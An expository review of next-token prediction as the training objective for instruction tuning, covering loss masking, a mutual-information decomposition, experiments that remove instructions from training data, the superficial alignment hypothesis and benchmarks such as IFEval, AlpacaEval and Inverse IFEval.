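# Next-token prediction as the training objective for instruction following: its limits and the proposed alternatives

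## What does instruction tuning train a model to do?

Instruction tuning trains a large language model to answer a request instead of carrying on from it. Developers take a model that can continue any text and train it further on requests paired with reference responses. The objective is next-token prediction, as in the earlier and much larger stage of training, so the model learns to give high probability to each token of the reference response, given everything before it. Critics argue that this rewards reproducing responses and only indirectly rewards doing what the instruction says, and some researchers have proposed changing the objective.

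A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and repeats. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjust its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) compare the procedure with a guessing game devised by the mathematician Claude Shannon. A player guesses a hidden text from left to right, hears the right answer after each mistake, and goes on from the correct text. Similarly, each prediction in training starts from the reference text so far, regardless of what the model would have written, a practice called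 teacher forcing.

Base models often fail at tasks that their training has in some sense covered. In an example Jurafsky and Martin give from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog" produced "The small dog crossed the road." That is a reasonable guess at how a web page might continue. Instruction tuning corrects such failures by training the model on a large collection of worked examples. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) assembled one such collection of nearly 18 million training examples from 1,545 language tasks, each with some form of instruction.

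### The loss and its mask

Write I for the instruction, x for the input it applies to (which may be empty) and y for the reference response, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The standard loss is the negative log-likelihood of the response, also known as cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | I, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the response tokens only. The instruction and the input serve as context, but the loss has no term for predicting them, which practitioners call loss masking. Iyer and colleagues use exactly this loss, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) divides it by the number of response tokens. According to *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of RLHF Book, an online textbook on training after pretraining, masking is used so that the model learns to write replies and not to predict users' queries.

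This training example reuses the small dog, with the reference response "Le petit chien". The probabilities below are invented, and the token that ends the response is left out.

| Text given as context | Token to predict | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate to | French | any | none (masked) |
| Translate to French: The small | dog | any | none (masked) |
| Translate to French: The small dog | Le | 0.625 | 0.470 |
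| Translate to French: The small dog Le | petit | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Translate to French: The small dog Le petit | chien | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The three probabilities multiply to 0.4, and the three losses add up to 0.92, which is −log 0.4 (natural log). The fourth row shows teacher forcing. The context for the next prediction contains "Le" even if the model would have started with "Un".

A chat template, a fixed pattern of special markers, surrounds the request and shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. For conversations with several turns, some trainers compute the loss only on the model's last reply, while others compute it on all the model's replies. Both groups mask what the user wrote.

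Instruction tuning is the second of four stages in Jurafsky and Martin's account of how developers build a modern model. The third is preference optimisation, where each training example holds two responses to one request, and the model learns to make the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to people's choices, as Shi (2025) explains in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own responses and an automatic check decides the reward, for instance by testing whether the answer to a sum is correct. Both later stages supply information about bad responses, which the loss above never does. However,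 they normally start from the instruction-tuned model, so what that model learned still affects them.

### The complaint

Lou, Zhang and Yin (2023) list the training objective among the open problems in their survey, *Large Language Model Instruction Following*. They write that a model is meant to learn to follow instructions by observing many tasks, yet the usual objective is still to maximize the likelihood of reference outputs. They call this an "implicit instruction following objective" and warn that a model can learn to produce output y for input x "without really understanding the meaning of instructions". They would like an objective that teaches instruction following explicitly, partly because they hope it would need fewer labelled examples.

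The survey gives this as a possibility and offers no measurement of how often it happens. "Understanding" is also hard to test. A more tractable version of the worry asks how much of a response's probability depends on the instruction being there at all, and elementary probability gives a way to write that down. The probability of the instruction and the response together, given the input, factors in two ways:

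p(I | x) · p(y | I, x) = p(y | x) · p(I | x, y)

Dividing by p(I | x) and taking logarithms gives

log p(y | I, x) = log p(y | x) + log [p(I | x, y) / p(I | x)]

The first term on the right is how likely the response is without the instruction. The second is the pointwise mutual information between instruction and response, which is how much more likely the response becomes given the instruction or, equivalently, how much more likely the instruction becomes given the response.

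Suppose "Le petit chien" has probability 0.001 after "The small dog" alone, and 0.4 when the instruction to translate into French comes first. Then

−6.91 + 5.99 = −0.92

and the instruction has made the response 400 times as likely. Read in the other direction, if 2 requests in 1,000 about this phrase ask for French, then 80% of the requests that got this particular response did. (A real language model need not satisfy the identity when run in both directions, since nothing forces its guesses about instructions to agree with its guesses about responses. The usual way round this is to run the model on the response with and without the instruction and take the difference of the two log-probabilities.)

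Suppose a second model translates everything into French. It gives "Le petit chien" probability 0.4 with or without the instruction, so its sum is −0.92 + 0 = −0.92. The training loss on this example is the same for both models, but the second model would still give the French phrase probability 0.4 if it were told to translate into German. The standard loss constrains only the total, so it can reward a model for producing y from x while ignoring I.

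Next-token training can still reward a model for using the instruction. If half the training examples for "The small dog" ask for French and half for German, a model that ignores the instruction cannot give both translations a probability above 0.5. Its average loss is then at least log 2 (about 0.69) per example, which a model that uses the instruction can avoid. The pressure to use the instruction therefore depends on how much the right response in the training data varies with the instruction when the input stays the same. When the input alone nearly determines the response, there is little pressure. Whether real training data are like this is an empirical question.

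The decomposition also can't show whether a response followed every part of an instruction, because high mutual information only shows that some part affected the response. Many requests, such as "Write a poem about cheese without using commas", are all instruction and have no separate input. Any poem about cheese is far more likely after this request than after nothing, so its mutual information with the request will be large even if it is full of commas.

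### What counts as following an instruction

The cheese poem illustrates an ambiguity in the phrase "following instructions", which covers at least three abilities. If a user writes "Translate to French, in capital letters: The small dog", the correct reply is "LE PETIT CHIEN". A model that writes "crossed the road" has continued the text instead of answering. One that replies "Der kleine Hund" has answered but done the wrong task, and one that replies "Le petit chien" has done the right task but left out the capital letters.

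Answering a prompt instead of continuing it seems to be the easiest of these to teach. RLHF Book describes a small exercise that trains a base model of about a billion parameters on human-written examples. The model at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it gives concise answers and stops. A model could learn much of this without attending to the content of any particular instruction, because nearly every training example reinforces it. In the decomposition, the first term can account for this change, since it makes text in the form of an answer more likely whatever the instruction.

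The survey's complaint is mainly about whether a model does the right task, and the hard case is a task absent from training. Withholding a single dataset may not test this. The collection Super-NaturalInstructions, for example, includes 25 datasets for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), so withholding one would leave 24 near-copies in the training data. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, therefore recommend grouping similar tasks and withholding a whole group. Evaluators then often score the output by comparing it with a reference answer. Lou and colleagues object that such comparisons reward superficial similarity and reveal little about whether a response satisfies the instruction, which is close to their objection to the training loss.

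Two other kinds of measurement need no reference answer. A program can check whether the response meets stated requirements, or a language model can judge the response.

The best-known test of the first kind is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). Each of its 541 prompts contains one or more requirements, drawn from 25 types that a short program can verify, such as a minimum number of words, a forbidden keyword, output in JSON format, a fixed closing phrase or the absence of commas. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of requirements met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts with every requirement met. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 83.6% on the first and 76.9% on the second under "strict" scoring. "Loose" scoring also accepts a response if an edited copy passes, for instance one without the first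 line or the bold type. This allows a response that put the required closing phrase in bold to pass, but it can also pass one that broke a word limit, so Zhou and colleagues treat loose scoring as a supplement.

IFEval scores responses objectively but ignores their content. In one prompt, the model must say in fewer than 487 words who built the first artificial ice rink. The scoring program only counts the words, so a short answer that names the wrong builder passes. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about using such prompts in training, where the program verifies the form of the output but not whether the response is correct.

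IFEval also allows a rough check of how much the instruction contributes, in the spirit of the decomposition. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a trained add-on for steering models, reports prompt-level accuracy for five open models. They scored between 61.7% and 83.4% with the instruction in the prompt, and about 10% without it. Ordinary answers therefore happen to meet some requirements, but most of the score depends on the instruction. The survey's worry cannot be true of these models in its most sweeping form. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where the input suggests its own answer, because IFEval tests requirements, such as avoiding commas, that few people follow unless asked.

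AlpacaEval is the standard example of the second kind. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a test of 805 instructions chosen to represent what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. The model under test and a fixed baseline model each respond to every instruction. A third model, the judge, reads both responses and gives a probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. Version 1.0 uses OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline and the later version uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, so their win rates are not comparable.

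The judge can assess relevance, tone and usefulness, which IFEval does not measure. It also has biases, and the best documented is that it favors longer responses. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary responses fell to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. They corrected for length with a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model responded, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimated win rate for responses of equal length. This narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. *SP^2DPO* (2026), on a variant of DPO, still uses both the raw and the corrected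 rate.

Even a corrected win rate measures overall preference, so a charming response that ignores a word limit may beat a dull one that respects it. There is also some evidence that training choices that improve answer quality do not always improve compliance. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) compared methods for picking a small, high-quality subset of training examples. The selected subsets improved results on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset was consistently better on IFEval. The paper's explanation is that compliance with explicit requirements depends more on the range of the data than on the quality of each example. It did not isolate the cause, but the result is enough reason not to treat better answer quality as evidence of better compliance.

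## How much do models learn from the instructions, and how much from the responses alone?

Researchers can test what a model learns from the instructions in its training data by damaging or deleting them and retraining the model. If the retrained model does about as well as the original, the instructions can't have taught the original much. Researchers ran several such experiments in 2023 and 2024, and in most of them performance fell only slightly. That could mean that fitting responses teaches a model little about instructions, as the critics suspect. It could also mean that the base model already connects instructions with suitable responses, which leaves little to teach.

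### Damaged instructions

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained a 770-million-parameter version of T5, Google's language model, on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, the collection mentioned above. They tested it on 119 others. Each task has a definition, which explains what to do, and some worked examples. Each prompt contained the definition, two worked examples and the input.

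Kung and Peng then simplified every definition, in both training and testing. For classification tasks, they kept only the labels the model could choose from. For example, one original definition presents a short story with two possible middles, numbered 1 and 2, and asks for the one that makes the story incoherent. The simplified definition is "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that ask for free text, they removed the whole definition. Models trained on the simplified definitions scored almost the same as models trained on the full ones, with 10 to 800 training examples per task. They also tried empty definitions for all tasks, and concluded that a definition helps, but only by telling the model which outputs are allowed.

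The worked examples could have shown the models what to do, so Kung and Peng corrupted those too. In a separate experiment with one example per prompt, they used examples whose answers had the right form but were wrong. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained on wrong examples did almost as well as models trained on correct ones, and with 200 they did slightly worse. Wrong examples in the prompts at test time hurt every model's performance, especially on tasks such as completing an analogy (soda is to can as water is to what?). Even the model trained on wrong examples did worse, so it still relied on the example in the prompt, although this training had given it no reason to. It probably learned to do this in pretraining.

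Kung and Peng compared a tuned T5 model with random guessing among the allowed labels. Before tuning, T5 gave an allowed label on 27% of classification questions and the correct answer on 12.8%. After tuning on one example per task, it gave an allowed label on 97% and the correct answer on 43%. Random guessing gets 42.6% right, so nearly all of the initial gain in accuracy could come from learning to answer with a label. With 200 examples per task, accuracy reached 52%, which is too high for guessing to explain.

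Bad formatting can also hide ability. T0, another instruction-tuned model, scored 34.0% on these tasks, worse than guessing, but it gave an allowed label only 65% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to the allowed labels, it scored 51.3%.

In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) removed one kind of content at a time from the definitions in the same collection and retrained three models after each removal. The table gives Rouge-L scores, which measure how much wording a response shares with the reference answer in the same order.

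| Definition in training and testing | BART-Large (400 million parameters) | T5-Large (770 million) | T5-XL (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40.2 | 47.6 | 53.6 |
| No description of the input | 39.8 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Words in random order | 39.7 | 45.3 | 48.6 |
| No information about labels | 37.0 | 43.6 | 43.9 |
| No definition | 38.6 | 43.6 | 44.3 |

Removing the information about labels hurt performance at least as much as removing the whole definition, which agrees with Kung and Peng. But removing the definition hurt larger models more, with losses of 1.5, 4.0 and 9.4 points as model size increased. On free-text tasks, which have no labels, the largest model still lost 5.2 points without the definition. The finding that models need only the labels may therefore be partly a result of testing small models.

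The models also used the explanations of what the labels meant, not just their names. On tasks whose labels had appeared in training, removing these explanations lowered scores by 13.2 points, while removing the list of labels did not lower them. Yin and colleagues suggest that a label can mean different things in different tasks, and that the explanation specifies which meaning applies.

In another test, they deleted phrases from the definitions as long as the trained model's answers got no worse. This removed 59% of the tokens for T5-XL, often including the main verb, and raised its score on fresh examples from 50.3 to 53.1. This kind of search finds wording that suits a particular model. It shows that much of a human-written definition is useless to the model, though the model may depend heavily on the rest.

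Kung and Peng also report a contrary result, from a 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca that they tested without training it on the collection. When they simplified the definitions, its score fell by 3.4 points on classification and by 9.6 points on free-text tasks, from 44.4 to 34.8. The simplified prompt for free-text tasks contained only one worked example and the input, so Alpaca must have been using information from the definition. Part of the drop may come from the unfamiliar form of the prompt. When Kung and Peng trained one copy of Alpaca on the full definitions and another on the simplified ones, the gap on free-text tasks was only 3 points.

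The prompts in all these tests normally included worked examples, from which a model can often infer the task. Chatbot users rarely supply any.

### Responses without instructions

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, studied such open-ended requests, and they removed the instructions from training altogether. They call the method response tuning. An empty string takes the place of the instruction, and the loss becomes

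L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Response tuning directly trains only the first term of the decomposition in the previous section, the probability of the response without the instruction. If the resulting model follows instructions, most of the connection between instruction and response must come from pretraining. In a blog post also called *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt recalls expecting "a nonsense model" and running the experiment only to make sure.

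The team used two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama-2 and OLMo, and the 1,030 examples of LIMA, a small, carefully chosen dataset. They compared each resulting model with the same base model after ordinary instruction tuning on LIMA, using AlpacaEval's length-corrected win rate, where 50% is a tie.

| What the base model received | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% | 4.7% |
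| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Math word problems only | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems only | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs only | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes only | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games only | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Three hand-written rules, no training | 24.4% | not tested |

Training on instructions still helped, since the fully tuned model won more often. Tests did not support two other explanations for the narrow gap. The chat template labels the two speakers "user" and "assistant", which might have indicated what the model should do, but with the labels "A" and "B", Llama-2's win rate was still 41.8%. Some responses also reveal the instruction by restating the question at the start. After GPT-4 found and rewrote 99 of these, OLMo's win rate hardly changed.

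The middle rows come from ordinary instruction tuning on a single type of task. A model tuned only on poems usually didn't answer other requests in verse, and a model tuned on math problems gave a fairly normal answer to a question about how US states got their names. The training showed mainly in small habits. The math model often ended its answers with four hash signs and a number, as its training examples did. It followed their style closely only when a question resembled them. The chess models were the exception, answering nearly everything with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues speculate that this is partly because nearly all the games open with one of a few moves, which makes the start of a response very predictable.

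The three rules are perhaps the most telling result, because they involve no training at all. At each step, a short program gives every token a score r, multiplies the base model's probability for the token by eʳ, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The rules are:

- The score of the token that ends the response rises with length, by 15 points over 250 tokens. After 100 tokens the score is 6, which makes stopping about 400 times as likely relative to the other tokens as it would otherwise be.
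- Fifteen tokens have a fixed score. Angle brackets and words such as "I" and "should" become less likely, which discourages the model from repeating the template or making excuses. List markers, line breaks and exclamation marks become more likely.
- Every token already used in the response gets a score of −1.5, which cuts its relative probability by nearly four fifths.

Dropping any one rule reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%. The team chose the scores by hand using a separate set of test requests, and many of the answers are poor. But none of the rules depends on what the user asked for, so whatever makes the answers fit the requests was already in the base model.

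Hewitt and colleagues suggest why base models don't follow instructions without tuning. A base model may assign the right response a higher probability than other responses, but assign a still higher probability to a different kind of text, such as another question. To check, they paired an instruction with its own response and with the response to another, randomly chosen instruction. Llama-2-7B gave the matching response the higher probability in 80.4% of cases before any tuning and in 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Making responses in general more likely should therefore often be enough to make a suitable one the most probable text.

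This is a fairly easy test. Two random instructions usually concern different subjects, so a model can pass by preferring text on the right subject. For example, a recipe for tiramisu is more likely to follow a question about tiramisu than an essay on the names of US states is. A harder test would be whether the model prefers "Le petit chien" to "Der kleine Hund" after a request for French, because both responses fit the input and only the instruction determines which is correct.

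An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently developed response tuning in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* and tested it on four newer models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. They also had three students rate answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that the students found acceptable.

| Training data | With instructions | Responses only |
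|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (52,000 examples) | 99% | 97% |
| Dolly (15,000) | 96% | 87% |
| LIMA (1,000) | 93% | 87% |

The students accepted only 5% of the untuned model's answers, so response tuning achieved most of the improvement. With the Dolly data, however, 13% of the response-tuned model's answers were unacceptable, compared with 3% after full tuning.

An and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn when to refuse from responses alone. They mixed 100 to 500 refusals of unsafe requests into 1,000 ordinary responses and left out the requests. The models came to refuse unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on requests paired with responses, though they needed more examples, and they did not refuse harmless requests much more often. However, the refusals explained the safety policy behind them, so they revealed a lot about the kind of request they answered.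 Any response does this to some extent. An itinerary for Paris, for example, more or less implies that somebody asked for one.

Two further experiments make the base model's contribution clearer. In one, An and colleagues left the base models' weights unchanged and put three ordinary responses and a refusal into the prompt, again without the requests. The models answered about as well as when the prompt included the requests. In the other, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 passages from news articles, which GPT-4o had rewritten in a clearer and more suitable tone. The model answered a wide range of requests appropriately, in the concise style of the news.

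Training on pairs helped most clearly when requests contained detailed requirements. An and colleagues used InFoBench, which splits each of 500 requests into separate requirements and counts how many the response meets. With the Alpaca data, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of the requirements after full tuning and 69% after response tuning, and Gemma-2-9B met 79% and 74%. One request was for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned model wrote suitable questions but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Like the translation without capital letters in the previous section, the response did the right task but missed part of the request.

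### Does tuning teach only style?

*LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which formats to use with users. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough, which is why the LIMA dataset has only about 1,000. Response tuning suggests that even those examples need not show which request each response answers.

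Comparisons of models before and after tuning partly support the hypothesis. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) had a tuned model write a response, then measured how likely the base model was to choose each token given the same preceding text. They tested full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, and LoRA, which leaves them fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. After LoRA training, the tuned and base models mostly agreed. Their differences were concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence, which suggests that LoRA had mainly taught the model how to begin. Enlarging the dataset from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 made little difference to the quality of the responses.

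Full fine-tuning changed the choice of tokens much more than LoRA did, and throughout the sentence, but it gave worse results. A LoRA model trained on 1,000 examples gave more accurate and more useful answers than a fully fine-tuned one trained on 326,000. When fully fine-tuned models got facts wrong, they had often copied the wrong words from similar training examples. Even on this evidence, the claim that tuning only teaches style is too simple, because whether tuning changes more than style depends on how the training is done. The deeper changes can also be harmful.

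Chatterjee and colleagues found something similar with a coarser measure. The average probability of training responses, given their prompts, was nearly the same after standard instruction tuning as in the base model. However, both comparisons make the base model look better than it would if it wrote the whole response itself, because it is given the response so far, as in teacher forcing. Once a response has begun "Alabama: Named after the", even a model that would never have started an answer that way can continue it well. A few different choices at the start can lead to a completely different response while hardly affecting the average probability.

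In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) dispute the claim that tuning adds no abilities. They fine-tuned models from three families on increasing numbers of examples and measured their scores on math, coding, multi-step questions and IFEval. Scores rose roughly as a power of the number of examples, though less predictably for instruction following than for math. In the math and multi-step tasks, most formatting errors were gone after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as examples were added.

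Their results also give a reason to be wary of win rates. They trained Llama-3-8B either on LIMA or on 1,000 worked math problems. On new math problems of the same kind, the LIMA model was right 14.7% of the time and the math model 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4% of cases and the math model's in 0.24%. On multi-step questions, it did favor the more accurate model. Hewitt and colleagues relied on a similar judge, so a win rate of 43% may partly mean that response tuning reproduces the style of a good answer. The students' ratings make it unlikely that style is the only explanation, and the InFoBench results show where the resemblance ends.

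Much of this disagreement depends on what "superficial" means. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) counts a change as superficial if adjusting the last layer of the base model can reproduce it. Such adjustments were enough to remove toxic output, but accuracy on math problems was 14%, well below the fully tuned model's.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that adjusting the last layer is an inefficient way to adapt a model, and propose to measure how much information adaptation needs. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

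C(T at δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches a score of δ on T, given θ

The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights. If a task is hard without the model but needs only a short program with it, most of the necessary information was already in the model. No one can compute the shortest program, so the reported figures are upper limits on its length.

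Without adaptation, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of grade-school math problems, but a program of only 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Instruction following took a longer program. After pretraining, Olmo3-7B needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best IFEval score, 68.5%. After the developers' complete training, including the stages that follow instruction tuning, programs longer than about a kilobyte brought little further improvement, though that training had included practice data for IFEval, which may account for part of the difference. On this view, Raghavendra and colleagues are right that scores rise with more examples, and LIMA is right that very little adaptation can achieve a good deal. They disagree mainly because LIMA did not specify how high a score its hypothesis applied to.

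### What the base model already has

The two explanations from the start of this section are compatible. Fine-tuning may teach little about instructions because the base model needs little teaching. But the explanations have different implications for requests that the base model handles badly. If the objective teaches little about instructions, standard tuning won't help much with those requests, however well it works on the rest.

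The experiments on T5 are the best evidence that the objective can fail to teach a model to use instructions. T5 trained on hundreds of tasks with full definitions did no better than a copy trained on only the labels and the worked examples. Lou and colleagues raised this concern in their survey, that a model could learn to produce the output without needing the instruction. The hand-written rules and the response-only prompts are the best evidence that the base model can already connect requests with answers, because nothing in them could have taught it to do so.

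Comparisons across model sizes support the same conclusion. Yin and colleagues trained all three of their models to fit responses on the same tasks, and the largest made much more use of the definitions. Because the objective was the same, the difference must come from the models, which differ in pretraining and capacity. In a related result, An and colleagues found that response tuning came closer to full tuning in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model than in a 2-billion-parameter one. Neither comparison separates the effect of size from that of the amount or kind of pretraining.

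The objective does teach some instruction following, since the same loss on the same responses produced better compliance on InFoBench when the model could see the instructions. The survey's complaint therefore seems too strong for ordinary requests to models of this size. It is more plausible for exact requirements, where the base model's knowledge of how requests are usually answered helps least. Even there, an advantage of 5 to 8 points does not show whether a different objective would have done better.

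Nearly all the models in the experiments that removed instructions had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and all date from 2024 or before. More recent work mostly approaches the question indirectly. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter base model on data whose reasoning had been deliberately corrupted. It concludes that fine-tuning examples only need the right form, because reinforcement learning can then improve the reasoning. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) tested whether models keep track of where things are in a story. Instruction tuning improved answers to explicit questions by up to 52.4 points, but an implicit measure of the same ability did not improve, and in the smallest tuned model it fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. Both results fit the idea that tuning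 mainly makes existing abilities usable.

Other recent work finds that tuning also changes a model's internal processing. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) reports that base and instruction-tuned models process repeated information differently, and cites earlier evidence that tuning redirects the model's attention toward relationships that matter for the instruction. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) shows that the apparent size of the change depends on how it is measured. Fine-tuning barely changed the direction of a small model's internal activations, with a similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical. When Chopra broke the activations down into more interpretable features, the similarity fell as low as 0.56. The model had already been instruction-tuned, so the study provides little evidence about how a base model learns to follow instructions.

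An and colleagues attribute base models' ability to match responses to requests to ordinary web text, such as the question-and-answer threads of Stack Exchange. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers increasingly include instruction data in pretraining. They chose OLMo because its developers had not done so intentionally, and it gave much the same results as Llama-2. With either source, the model learned the connection by next-token prediction, from a far larger and more varied body of text than any instruction-tuning dataset, and usually with a loss on the questions as well as the answers. The experiments therefore count against the idea that next-token prediction cannot teach a model to follow instructions. They do not settle whether the short period of fine-tuning, with its narrower data and masked loss, can correct the cases that pretraining got wrong.

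## Do current models still do the usual thing when told to do something else?

The imaginary model from the first section, which translates everything into French, appears to follow instructions until someone asks for German. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 therefore combine familiar tasks with unusual instructions, so that a model's normal response is wrong. Small models fail these tests most of the time. The best recent models fail much less often, though their remaining failures are only loosely related to general ability.

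### Wrong answers on request

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of instruction-tuned models from Alibaba. Each model answered every question under a normal instruction and again under one that changed the goal. Under the changed instruction, the model had to pick a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, give the opposite label when classifying a text's sentiment as positive or negative, and return twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems. The experiment used three datasets for each task and three wordings of each instruction.

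A model that gives a wrong answer on request may simply not know the right one. To deal with this, Farajidizaji and Raina count only the questions that the model gets right under the normal instruction. If y is the correct answer, a the model's answer under the normal instruction and b its answer under the changed one, then

failure rate = P(b = y | a = y)

Suppose a model normally answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and still answers 60 of those 80 correctly when told to answer wrongly. Its failure rate is 60/80, or 75%. Dividing by all 100 questions would make weak models look more compliant, because they normally answer fewer questions correctly.

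The table shows the failure rate in percent, averaged over the three wordings, by number of parameters.

| Task and dataset | 0.8 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong option: RACE-Middle (reading) | 95.7 | 98.0 | 80.7 | 25.1 | 4.2 |
| Wrong option: ARC-Challenge (science) | 79.8 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 20.1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong option: OpenBookQA (science) | 70.6 | 83.6 | 30.8 | 15.7 | 1.4 |
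| Opposite label: short informal texts | 95.7 | 89.8 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 2.7 |
| Opposite label: film reviews | 93.6 | 84.1 | 36.8 | 49.9 | 8.6 |
| Opposite label: financial news | 97.7 | 94.1 | 32.5 | 57.3 | 2.4 |
| Double the answer: MAWPS | 60.8 | 24.2 | 25.2 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Double the answer: ASDiv | 60.1 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| Double the answer: MultiArith | 60.7 | 21.5 | 19.9 | 5.2 | 17.7 |

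A model that chose at random would fail 25% of the time with four options and 50% with two labels. The smallest models fail far more often than that, so they are still doing the normal task rather than just being confused by the instruction. The largest model nearly always follows the changed instruction.

Between these extremes, larger models don't always do better. On all three multiple-choice datasets, the 2-billion-parameter model fails more often than the smallest one. On film reviews and financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model does worse than the 4-billion one, and its results depend heavily on the wording. On financial news it averages 57.3% with a standard deviation of 47 points across three wordings, so one wording must have worked almost every time while the other two mostly failed.

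MultiArith is the only dataset where the largest model is clearly worse than the next largest. It has only 180 problems. The 27-billion-parameter model solves about 175 of them, but when told to double the answer, it returns the original answer for about 31 of those. The 9-billion-parameter model does this for about 7 of the 141 it solves. The rate also varies with the wording, with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Farajidizaji and Raina did not identify the cause, and the reversal does not appear on ASDiv.

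The arithmetic failure rates are probably too low. The scoring program checks only whether the response equals the original answer, so it doesn't count other wrong numbers as failures. A low rate therefore doesn't show that the model doubled the answer.

The researchers also switched reasoning off. For the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks, they treated the permitted option with the highest probability as the first token as the model's answer. To comply, a model had to identify the right answer and reject it in a single step. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might give them a chance to catch the mistake.

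### Breaking the annotators' conventions

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models of both kinds on instructions that break the conventions annotators follow when they write reference responses for instruction tuning. Annotators tend to put advice into lists, add comments to code, spell words correctly and give true answers. The team wrote instructions that break these conventions, used language models to generate more, and had experts review them. The test has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models judge the responses, and after some tuning their verdicts matched those of human experts 98% of the time.

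The table gives English scores in percent for two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, one that answers directly and one that reasons first, and for OpenAI's o3, which had the best overall English score in the study.

| Type of question | Example | Qwen3, direct | Qwen3, reasoning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty question | A sum with four options, all wrong | 34.8 | 5.9 | 56.7 |
| Intentional flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second, three in the third | 35.7 | 56.6 | 88.4 |
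| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 85.4 | 79.7 | 82.9 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of advice with no list and no paragraph breaks | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| Deliberate errors | Answer ten easy questions, but only five correctly | 21.9 | 58.4 | 78.9 |
| Altered classic problem | Two people run a 400-meter path at different speeds: how far does each run? | 46.8 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
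| Changed instructions | Withdraw several questions and ask how many sides a triangle has | 59.3 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| Counterfactual passage | Name an author using only a passage that gives the wrong one | 51.9 | 68.5 | 82.1 |
| All questions | | 40.3 | 54.2 | 75.7 |

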